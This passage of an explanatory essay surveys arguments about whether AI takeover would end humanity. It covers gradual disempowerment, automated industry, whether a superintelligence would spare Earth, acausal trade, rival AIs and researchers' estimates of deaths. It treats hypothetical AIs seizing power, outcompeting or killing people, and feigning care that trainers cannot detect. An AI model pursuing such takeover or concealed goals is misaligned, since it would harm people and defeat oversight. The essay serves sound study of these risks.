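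Owners sent many horses to slaughter, but they could also reduce the number by breeding fewer foals. Neither required anyone to hate horses. The United States now has about 7 million horses, more than in 1960, mostly because people enjoy riding and keeping them.

Comparing people to the horses that tractors replaced is frightening if we look only at wages, but people can also own property and vote for taxes on the machines that compete with them. Horses could do neither, and their owners decided whether they were worth feeding.

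### Owners and voters don't need wages

A person with enough land or shares can live without a job, and higher land prices would make landowners richer. Someone with 2,000 square metres of good farmland could cover it with solar panels, use an eighth of the power to grow food under lamps and sell the rest. Restrepo argues that the combined income from wages, land and other scarce resources would rise even if wages fell, and that people own those resources just as they own their labour.

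Some people own farmland or shares, but much of the world's population owns neither. If farmers in a valley sold their fields to a solar company one by one, each might profit while their labourers and the nearby town lost their food supply. Smith mentions a precedent from the late nineteenth century, when cash crops probably worsened a famine in India that killed millions, because the market gave distant buyers first claim on local land. The victims lived under colonial rule and could not vote to change this.

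People without property could still live on tax revenue, as Moravec expected, and the cost would be manageable. By the time solar panels needed as much land as all the world's crops, growing food for everyone under lamps would take an eighth of industry's power. After industry's power had doubled three more times, it would take less than 2 per cent. Money could prevent famine then, but it couldn't protect everyone from the heat that industry would cause later.

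*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a pathway in which widespread use of AI eliminates jobs, leaving people unable to afford to survive. This omits a step, because unemployed people starve only if they also have no property to live off and nobody supports them. For humanity to die out this way, nearly everyone would have to lose both their property and their political power.

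### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, try to explain how that could happen without a coup by AIs or people. They start by observing that in today's economy, people mostly produce things for other people. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to labour, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending. Companies serve ordinary people because those people have money, which they get mainly by working.

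Governments also need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. According to Kulveit and colleagues, this dependence does at least as much as elections to keep governments responsive. Even a dictator has to avoid provoking a revolt or a coup. If AIs did the work, paid for the state through taxes on their profits and ran the police, a government could ignore its citizens with few consequences for itself.

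Competition pushes companies and governments to hand decisions to machines. A company that insists on human approval for each decision loses business to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps human generals may fall behind a rival that automates. Young people also have less reason to train for work that a machine may soon take over, and as fewer people learn to do that work, the machine becomes more necessary.

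Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. People might stay rich while controlling a shrinking share of the economy, or they might struggle to meet basic needs in a world that looked wealthy. In the second case, AI companies would outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and suppliers might stop making things that only people use, because supplying machines had become more profitable. Some goods could still be cheap. Entertainment needs much less land than wheat does, so people might have unlimited entertainment but not enough food.

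A welfare state might not be a lasting solution. If people lived on government payments, they would depend completely on the government, while it would no longer depend on their taxes. They could afford what they need but would have less political power. The danger is that they would lose control of the payments, so a constitutional right to a share of land or of AI companies might be safer than an allowance that a government could cut.

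The best real-world evidence for this account comes from "rentier states", which live on oil or similar income rather than on taxes from their people. Kulveit and colleagues cite them to show that a government can become more independent of its citizens when it doesn't need their money. But several Gulf monarchies give their citizens generous subsidies despite allowing them little political power, and Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remains one. These examples are better evidence that people could lose their influence than that they would lose their food. Oil states also still rely on human soldiers and officials, so they can't show how a government would behave if it needed neither.

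### Industry that no longer serves people

Andrew Critch, who co-wrote the earlier story about farmland and solar panels, described similar futures in a 2021 essay, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In its stories, humanity dies out because of AI, although no single person or machine causes it. In one, automated companies, each only trying to keep up with its competitors, supply one another with materials, machinery and electricity until they need nothing from anyone outside the group.

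Critch later called this process "industrial dehumanization". In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, from 2024, he expects companies to automate one industry after another until the automated industries can sustain an economy without people. Pollution, resource depletion, war or some combination would then kill everyone. He gives this a 44 per cent chance of happening mostly between 2030 and 2040, with the last survivors dying between 2040 and 2050. These are his personal estimates rather than results from a model, and the timeline would require very fast industrial growth.

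Critch differs from Kulveit and colleagues on why nobody would stop it. He expects a growing and increasingly powerful group of people to be content with machines replacing humanity. His remedy is to strengthen industries that exist to care for people, which is why he went into health technology. In the same essay he compares this to regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation in its own favour. Companies that made money by keeping people healthy would lobby for laws that kept people alive.

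The essay also appeared on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, as *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI*. A reader there doubted that industry would be the cause of death, because technology advanced enough to run a whole economy without people would also offer much quicker ways to kill them, by accident or on purpose, and one of those would probably come first. The same reader asked how the caring industries would keep their influence, since they would need AI to stay competitive, and a hospital chain run by machines might drift away from its patients' interests, as any other company might.

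Another problem with the scenario in which companies starve people using obedient AIs is that shareholders, like rulers, would still need to eat. AIs that served them would keep enough farmland or grow lamps to feed them. The result might be mass death among people who owned nothing, but not extinction. Extinction would require AIs that did not serve human owners, perhaps because their companies had none, or because the owners had delegated so much that they no longer noticed what their companies were doing.

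### Whether people would resist

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticises gradual scenarios in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) for showing a society that slides into catastrophe without serious opposition. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse, such as job losses that weaken workers and so lead to more job losses. He expects the losses to provoke strikes, new parties and political backlash, which could slow or reverse automation. People might react even before the losses arrived, because they act on what they expect a technology to do, just as depositors who expect a sound bank to fail can cause it to fail.

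Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and resist, and answer that companies would use their new wealth to influence laws and public opinion, while countries and companies that held back would lose ground to the rest. This explains why resistance might fail, but not why there would be so little of it. Opposition to data centres has already begun, years before machines could outbid people for farmland. Smith's 2026 introduction mentions US senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for a hard cap on data centres.

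Jedlička argues that such a conflict would make the future harder to predict, with sudden changes of direction instead of a smooth decline. He doesn't claim that people would win. They would be strongest at the start, while the economy and the army still depended on them.

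## Whether an AI would spare the Earth

The last premise of the argument is that the AI has no sufficient reason to hold back. An AI that could take the whole planet might still leave it alone if it would lose almost nothing by doing so and had some small reason to. People who doubt this premise often begin by pointing out how large space is.

### The rest of the solar system

One objection is that a superintelligence would have no reason to disturb us because it could get nearly everything it wanted elsewhere. The Sun gives off about two billion times as much light as the Earth receives, and the other planets hold far more rock and metal than the Earth's crust.

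Soares replies in *but why would the ai kill us* that an indifferent AI can harvest both the Sun and the biosphere, just as the AI in the habitat example mined the asteroid and then took the habitat.

An AI might use the Earth's resources before those in space, because its first factories, mines and power stations would be ones that people had built here. People have long known that asteroids contain metal, but they still mine in Australia because nearby ore is so much cheaper to reach. A superintelligence would be far better than us at spaceflight, but it would also be better at mining, so the Earth's ore might still be easier to get.

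Plans for data centres in orbit give some idea of the difference in cost. In January 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites that would work as data centres, and Google plans to launch two test satellites by early 2027. Google's researchers estimate that a solar panel in the right orbit can produce up to eight times as much energy as one on the ground. They also think orbital data centres could roughly match the energy costs of ordinary ones if launch prices, now well over $1,000 a kilogram, fell to about $200, perhaps in the mid-2030s.

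Energy accounts for very little of that price. Lifting a kilogram completely out of the Earth's gravity takes at least 63 megajoules, or less than $2 worth of electricity at ten cents a kilowatt-hour. A panel weighing 10 kilograms per square metre would generate the energy needed to lift it in about a month of unbroken sunlight. An AI with much better launchers than ours might therefore start moving off the Earth quite early. But companies are interested in orbit partly because projects on the ground face queues for grid connections and objections from neighbours, and an AI that could simply take land would have neither problem.

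Space is so large that an AI could spare the Earth and lose only a small share of the resources within its reach, but this alone doesn't protect the Earth. Most of the serious disagreement is about whether the loss is small enough that an AI would accept it.

### The price of restraint

The Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's light. An AI that surrounded the Sun with collectors would have to give up at least that much to keep the Earth sunlit. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, for $77 of his $170 billion. The fact that Arnault could easily afford this is no reason to expect him to pay.

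Leaving a gap in the collectors would be more awkward than the figure suggests, because the Sun is much wider than the Earth. If the collectors were halfway between the Sun and the Earth, the gap would have to be half as wide as the Sun for us to see the whole Sun, and it would have to follow the Earth around its orbit. About 5 millionths of the Sun's light would pass through the gap, which is about 12,000 times what the Earth receives. Collectors further out could catch nearly all of the light that passed through and missed the Earth.

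If an AI that could travel between galaxies spared the Earth, it would lose more from the delay than from the sunlight it gave up, because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach. According to *A Map of the Universe*, no signal or rocket that left today could ever reach a galaxy with a redshift above 1.69. Redshift measures how far the expansion has stretched a galaxy's light on its way to us. The region still within reach contains about 2 × 10²¹ stars, or 3 per cent of those in the observable universe.

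The philosopher Toby Ord, in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, puts the annual loss at about one part in 5 billion. A little geometry gives nearly the same answer. On a map that leaves out the expansion, the boundary of the reachable region is about 16 billion light-years away and moves inward by one light-year a year. The volume inside shrinks three times as fast, in proportion, as the distance to the edge. A delay of *t* years therefore costs:

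share lost ≈ 3*t* / 16,000,000,000

This assumes travel at nearly the speed of light. Slower probes would reach fewer galaxies, but waiting would cost them about the same share.

In a 2023 comment on Soares's essay, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano guessed that keeping the planet livable would delay an AI by closer to a month than a year, and that killing humanity would gain it between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. Greenblatt, commenting on his own notes for Redwood Research, distinguishes two ways to spare people. Leaving the Earth's surface intact, with more of the growth in space, should delay the AI by less than three years and probably less than one. Moving people into shelters and then wrecking the surface should delay it by less than a year and probably less than a month. The table uses Ord's figure to convert these delays into stars.

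| What the AI does | Delay | Share of reachable stars lost | Stars lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the surface intact, at Greenblatt's upper limit | 3 years | 1 in 1.7 billion | 1.2 trillion |
| Leaves the surface intact, at his likelier limit | 1 year | 1 in 5 billion | 400 billion |
| Moves people into shelters first | 1 month | 1 in 60 billion | 33 billion |
| Gives humanity the Sun for good | none | 1 in 2 × 10²¹ | 1 |

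The delays are guesses, and a month for the shelters looks optimistic. Moving eight billion people in a month means moving about 270 million a day, roughly 20 times as many as the world's airlines carry. But even if the guesses are badly wrong, the share lost is tiny, at one part in 50 million for a delay of a century. An AI that could never leave the solar system would lose a similar share. The Sun should shine for about 5 billion more years, so a month of its light is also about one part in 60 billion of what is left.

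An impatient AI would lose far more by waiting. If each year of delay divides the value of everything by 1.1, a month's wait loses the AI 0.8 per cent of all it hopes to gain, nearly 500 million times as much as it loses in galaxies. Greenblatt counts impatience among the main reasons a slight wish to keep people alive might fail. He adds that impatient AIs would probably care less about taking over, because much of the value would be gone by the time they had won, and that they would be more willing to accept deals from people.

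### Whether slight concern would be enough

Christiano concludes that with so small a share of resources at stake, almost any preference about humanity, for or against, would matter more than the resources. A trillionth of the world's income is about $100 a year. People together spend far more than that on preserving the environment, respecting gods they don't believe in, and treating fictional characters well. He sees many ways an AI could come to care a little about the civilisation that made it, and knows of no plausible account of AI psychology that would let us be confident it wouldn't care at all.

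Soares replied in part that his essay was only about a truly indifferent AI and did not claim to show that AIs would be indifferent. But he also disagrees on substance, because he thinks that making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that survives as it grows more capable and reflects on its goals, is almost as hard as getting it to share human values in full.

In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI's concern for us would have to be of the right kind, so even a small amount may be harder to get than it sounds. They imagine an AI that devotes a billionth of the universe to "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish without safeguards, until somebody wished for humanity's destruction. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for ever. Or it might count all animals as people, nearly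 equally, and build a paradise for nematode worms, which outnumber every other kind of animal. An AI's other preferences would also interfere with its concern for us. People who love nature might remove the parasites from it if they could, and an AI that wanted to preserve us might want to edit us first.

Christiano took this up in the discussion under Soares's essay *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. He argues that ordinary kindness includes noticing how the other side feels about being helped. If people tried to help a weaker species and found that it regarded their help as no better than murder, most would try something else, without needing a theory of what the species would want after ideal reflection. Soares worried about subtler failures, in which people endorse each step but reach an outcome they would have rejected at the start. The exchange made Soares slightly more inclined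 to think that an AI might keep people alive and alter them rather than kill them.

Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagree about what the human example shows. Human beings are the only highly intelligent species we can observe, and they care somewhat about creatures that have no power over them. Yudkowsky attributes this to about ten accidents of our history, such as our need to trade favours and our habit of understanding others by imagining ourselves in their place. He expects few aliens, and essentially no AIs, to have gone through anything similar. Christiano draws the opposite conclusion. If ten separate things each pushed humans towards kindness, then kindness doesn't depend on a single unlikely event, and other minds may well have their own causes of it. AIs also learn from human writing, and their trainers reward them for behaving kindly.

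The rewards are weaker evidence than they seem. In *Niceness is unnatural*, Soares points out that people can often detect those who only pretend to care, so real concern is an advantage. An AI's trainers mostly see its behaviour, and can't yet tell reliably whether it reflects real concern. When a reader of Soares's first essay asked whether today's language models, which seem to care about people, count against his view, he answered that predicting how a caring person sounds is not much evidence of caring. That is right, but these models don't look indifferent, and they are still better evidence about future AIs than an imaginary paperclip-maker is.

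Another objection is that a "slight" preference for sparing the Earth might not lead an AI to spare it. A reader of Greenblatt's notes gave the example of a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents. Unless he likes variety, he buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 per cent of his budget on apples. In the same way, an AI might prefer a living Earth to a dead one and still prefer an extra galaxy to either.

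The figures in the table show how much depends on the kind of concern an AI has for humanity. An AI that values humanity as highly as a million stars won't accept a month's delay, because it would lose 33 billion stars. But if it sets aside a billionth of whatever it owns for our benefit, it can accept the delay, since that share is 60 times the loss. Greenblatt replied that he means the second kind of concern. He finds it natural, because even people who try to do the most good overall probably wouldn't wipe out an alien species to gain one more galaxy. His critic thought this was a human habit that training through rewards would be unlikely to reproduce.

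People seem to have both kinds. One commenter on *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly “nice”?* asks how many of your children would have to face starvation before you killed a dog for meat. For most dog owners the answer is presumably one, so their concern for dogs is real but easily outweighed. An AI that could turn any spare matter into something it loved as much as we love our children would face that choice everywhere. Another commenter, on *Cosmopolitan values don’t come free*, loathes factory farming and would give up a large part of his own resources to end it, but wouldn't miss chickens in a perfect world that had none.

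Slight preferences can also be hostile. In a comment on the same essay, a reader asked why an AI that had picked up a trillionth part of kindness from human culture wouldn't also have picked up the same amount of cruelty, or of pleasure in power. Christiano agreed that an AI might have preferences about people that conflict with what those people want. He claimed only that it probably wouldn't be neutral, so we can't predict its behaviour just by asking what would be most efficient.

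Yudkowsky replies that sparing us would still use some of the AI's resources, even if only a little. If Arnault spent his whole fortune $77 at a time, he could pay for fewer than 3 billion things, and there are far more than 3 billion things he could pay for. The AI would likewise need some reason to put resources toward our survival, and the small amount required doesn't provide one.

He is right about that, but humanity is not a random item. It made the AI, wrote most of what the AI learned from, and would probably be the only other civilisation the AI had ever met. Christiano seems to have the better case on extinction itself, because even a clumsy or distorted concern for humans could be enough to keep some of them alive, though it might not give them lives they would choose. Part of the disagreement is about the word "survival", since Soares doesn't count it as survival if an AI replaces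 us with an improved imitation.

### Usefulness, cooling and trade

An AI might also keep living things because it had a use for them. People keep about 1.5 billion cattle for this reason. Soares thinks one big reason the cattle are safe is that we can't yet turn their matter into anything more useful to us. If meat grown from cell cultures became good and cheap enough, the number of cattle could collapse, as the number of working horses did. By the same reasoning, an AI would trade with people only until it could make better trading partners out of the atoms in our bodies.

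Christiano uses cows to make a different point, that people care at least a little about what cows themselves want. They do, but they also slaughter roughly 300 million cattle a year. This fits his view fairly well, because beef is worth much more to people than a trillionth of their income. It also shows that slight concern for a creature can fail to protect it when sparing it means giving up more.

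The scientist James Lovelock argued in *Novacene* (2019) that machines would need the whole biosphere. He is best known for the Gaia hypothesis, which holds that living things help to keep the Earth fit for life. He thought an overheated planet would be as deadly to electronic beings as to us, so they would want to keep the Earth cool, and would keep plants and animals because these help to cool it.

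Machines would probably want cool surroundings, at least while they stayed on Earth. But living things would do little to cool a fast-growing industry. They lower the temperature mainly by taking carbon dioxide out of the air, which doesn't reduce waste heat, and the natural processes that lock carbon away in rock take hundreds of thousands of years to correct a large disturbance. An AI could also build shades in space. Offsetting a doubling of carbon dioxide would mean blocking about 1.7 per cent of the sunlight, which would take a little over 2 million square kilometres of material. An industry using five times as much energy as people do now would need a larger area than that in solar panels. For the reason Lovelock gives, machines might protect the biosphere for a few years, while they were still too weak to manage the climate themselves. That reason would apply more to plants and plankton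 than to people, who do little to keep the planet cool.

Trade could protect people even if the AI had no use for them, provided somebody else wanted them alive. Greenblatt suggests that the AI might one day meet aliens who would give it something in return for having kept humanity alive. Ordinary trade with humanity wouldn't be enough, because comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that our work is worth the sunlight we need. Yudkowsky compares relying on such trade to trying to sell Arnault a biscuit for $77. Even if the biscuit were worth that much to him, he could buy one for less elsewhere.

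He also considers "acausal trade", a proposed bargain between parties who can never communicate. Each works out what the other would do and acts as if they had an agreement. Suppose humans in some other branch of the universe kept control of their AIs. Those humans might devote a little of their wealth to things an AI like ours wants, if they could predict that such an AI would spare its own humans in return. Christiano mentions that people could also run simulations of AIs that wrongly believe they have already won, and reward the ones that behave kindly. An AI that couldn't rule out being in such a simulation would have a selfish reason to be kind.

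*Epistle to the Successor* is an open letter that asks a future AI to spare humanity and the ecological conditions humanity needs. It too argues that doing so may be in the AI's own best interest.

These ideas are strange but hard to dismiss, because an AI would give up so little by acting on them. A one-in-a-million chance of a reward worth a ten-thousandth of everything the AI owned would outweigh the loss from a month's delay. Greenblatt thinks trade is a somewhat likelier reason than kindness for an AI to spare people. In a comment, he gave about a 75 per cent chance that trade would make keeping people alive worth more than a ten-billionth of an AI's resources, assuming the AI takes such bargains seriously and nobody offers more for something else.

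The second condition is a big assumption, because the same calculation applies to any imaginable customer, including one who would pay for people frozen, scanned into a computer or kept in a zoo. A reader of Greenblatt's notes argued that an early AI would not know which customers existed, so its safest course would be to store a record of everyone, which it could later sell to almost anybody. Soares thinks it plausible that an AI would save our brain states to sell to aliens, but says that the theory behind one form of acausal cooperation has looked like "mumbojumbo" to him whenever he has examined it. Nobody has observed any of these customers, so the possibility of trade is a reason to be less sure of extinction but not something to rely on.

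### Rival AIs

These estimates all assume that sparing the Earth would only delay an AI's expansion. If several AIs were competing, one that paused could lose everything. Christiano considers such competition the most likely reason for humanity to die out after an AI takeover. The AIs would end up with almost exactly the same resources if they all expanded a few days later, but one that got a few days ahead of the others may be able to take a much larger share.

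Whether a few days would be decisive depends on how fast industry grows. Suppose two AIs have equal industries and one pauses.

| Doubling time | Size compared with rival after a 3-day pause | After a 1-month pause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 99 per cent | 94 per cent |
| 1 month | 93 per cent | 50 per cent |
| 1 week | 74 per cent | 5 per cent |

If industry doubles once a year, as in the estimates for early automated factories, an AI that pauses for a month ends up with only about 6% less industry than a rival that kept growing. With weekly doubling, it would have about a twentieth of its rival's industry and could not defend itself. Christiano's worry is therefore most serious at growth rates that nobody has shown to be possible for heavy industry, though a smaller lead could be decisive if the two sides were already close to war.

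A small extra risk of losing would also outweigh everything in the earlier calculation. If pausing for a month raised an AI's chance of defeat by one percentage point, it would lose a hundredth of what it could expect to win, which is about 600 million times the loss from the galaxies it would miss. A slight concern for humanity that was easily enough to justify losing those galaxies would be far too weak to justify the added risk.

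The AIs could avoid the problem by agreeing to pause together, since none would then fall behind. Each would need to check that the others were complying, which superintelligences might do better than governments. But being good at bargaining with one another wouldn't necessarily help us. Readers of Soares's essay argued over whether having many AIs would matter, and one pointed out that the AIs could divide the universe among themselves and leave humanity out of the negotiations.

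If there are many AIs, it is more likely that at least one cares about people, and it could compensate the others for waiting a month, since they would lose little by the delay. Greenblatt notes that an AI might also spare people during a struggle because it wanted human allies. But he expects fast growth if even some of the AIs want it, unless the others stop them.

Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain an overwhelming advantage. If he is right, rivalry is a minor danger, and whether that AI would spare the Earth depends on what it cares about.

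### Estimates of how many would die

Several of these writers have given numerical estimates. All the figures in the table apply only if AIs take over, so they are not estimates of the overall chance that people will die because of AI.

| Who and when | Estimate, given an AI takeover |
|---|---|
| Christiano, 2023 | About a 50 per cent chance that billions die |
| Greenblatt, 2023 | A one-in-three chance that everyone dies |
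| Greenblatt, 2023, revised later | A 40 per cent chance that more than half of people die, and 20 per cent that more than 99 per cent do |
| Greenblatt, notes of 2025 | About half of all people die on average, with a 25 per cent chance of extinction |
| Levin, replying to the notes | About 89 per cent of people die on average |

In his notes on industrial expansion, Greenblatt estimates that AIs are about 85 per cent likely to have at least a small motive to keep people alive, whether from concern or from trade. He gives a 20 per cent chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough, because the AIs might be impatient, race one another, or never get round to such a tiny priority. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives a roughly 70 per cent chance that people are safe from industrial expansion. He raises that slightly because the motive might be large and AIs might not want rapid growth, which leaves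 a 25 per cent chance that industry kills a large fraction of people.

The result depends almost entirely on the 85 per cent chance assigned to an AI caring even a little. A critic who commented on the Redwood Research notes said he couldn't go above 10 to 15 per cent. He gave about 1 per cent to preferences left over from training, 1 per cent to bargains with humans in other branches of the universe, and 5 to 10 per cent to aliens. Using 12 per cent in the same multiplication lowers the chance that people are safe from industrial expansion from about 70 per cent to about 10 per cent.

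In a later comment, Greenblatt raised his estimate of the chance that rapid industrial expansion would kill more than half of humanity from 25 per cent to perhaps 35, and put the chance of something close to extinction at perhaps 25 per cent. He said much of the change came from uncertainty about what should count as extinction.

Levin's figure is higher because he doubts that an AI would kill many people but not everyone. He notes that nobody dies in most airliner accidents and everybody dies in about half of the fatal ones, because only a narrow range of speeds and angles kills some passengers and spares the rest. He expects an AI either to be unable or unwilling to kill many people, or to have far more power than it needs to kill everyone. Without assuming a takeover, he gives a 63 per cent chance that superintelligence kills fewer than one person in a hundred, and a 29 per cent chance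 that it leaves nobody alive, or only a tiny remnant in something like a zoo. The analogy doesn't prove much, since an AI, unlike a crashing aeroplane, can choose how many people to kill.

These numbers are judgements rather than measurements. Nobody has seen an AI takeover, and Greenblatt lowered his estimates and then raised them again without any experiment in between. One reader of his notes wondered whether anyone knows enough to give a number. The figures still help show where people disagree. Christiano, Greenblatt and their critics mostly accept that industry could kill everyone and that preventing this would take little of the AI's resources. They disagree about whether the AI would have any reason to prevent it.

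Even at the optimistic end of the range, half of humanity would die on average, which means more than four billion deaths. Greenblatt thinks that moderate disagreements about the figure shouldn't change what anyone does, and Christiano considers the danger unacceptable whether the chance of billions of deaths is 10, 50 or 90 per cent.

### Whether nature would outlast people

The thought that nature would recover without us, which some people find comforting, fits a disaster like nuclear war better than an AI takeover. Forests might grow back over ruined cities after a nuclear war because the sunlight and soil would be free for other species to use, whereas machines would still be using them after an AI takeover.

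In an online debate, one side put the chance that nature would survive an AI that had killed every human at less than 0.1 per cent. The other side put it at about 1 per cent, and said that part of this figure reflected doubt about its own reasoning. It argued that conservation might be a fairly simple goal for an AI to pick up, since many people value it. It also described an AI that could seize power only by exterminating people, but had no reason to destroy forests once it was in charge. The two sides disagreed much more about a disaster that killed most people but left a few. In that case, the second side gave nature a chance of tens of per cent, because an AI that spared some people might spare other things too.

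An AI might equally save people and let the rest of the biosphere die. On Greenblatt's figures, sheltering people could delay an AI by a month, while keeping the Earth's surface intact could delay it by up to three years, so an AI with only a slight concern for humanity would have a reason to choose shelters. An AI that cared as much about whales and chimpanzees as about us would have to keep whole oceans and forests functioning. One reader of the notes took this as a reason to think an AI would be less likely to spare people, because it would have to give up much more to save everything.

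The answer also depends on what counts as nature. Some microbes live kilometres underground, and a few can grow at 120°C. They could survive heat that would kill every forest and anyone whose shelter failed, unless the AI eventually used the rock they live in.
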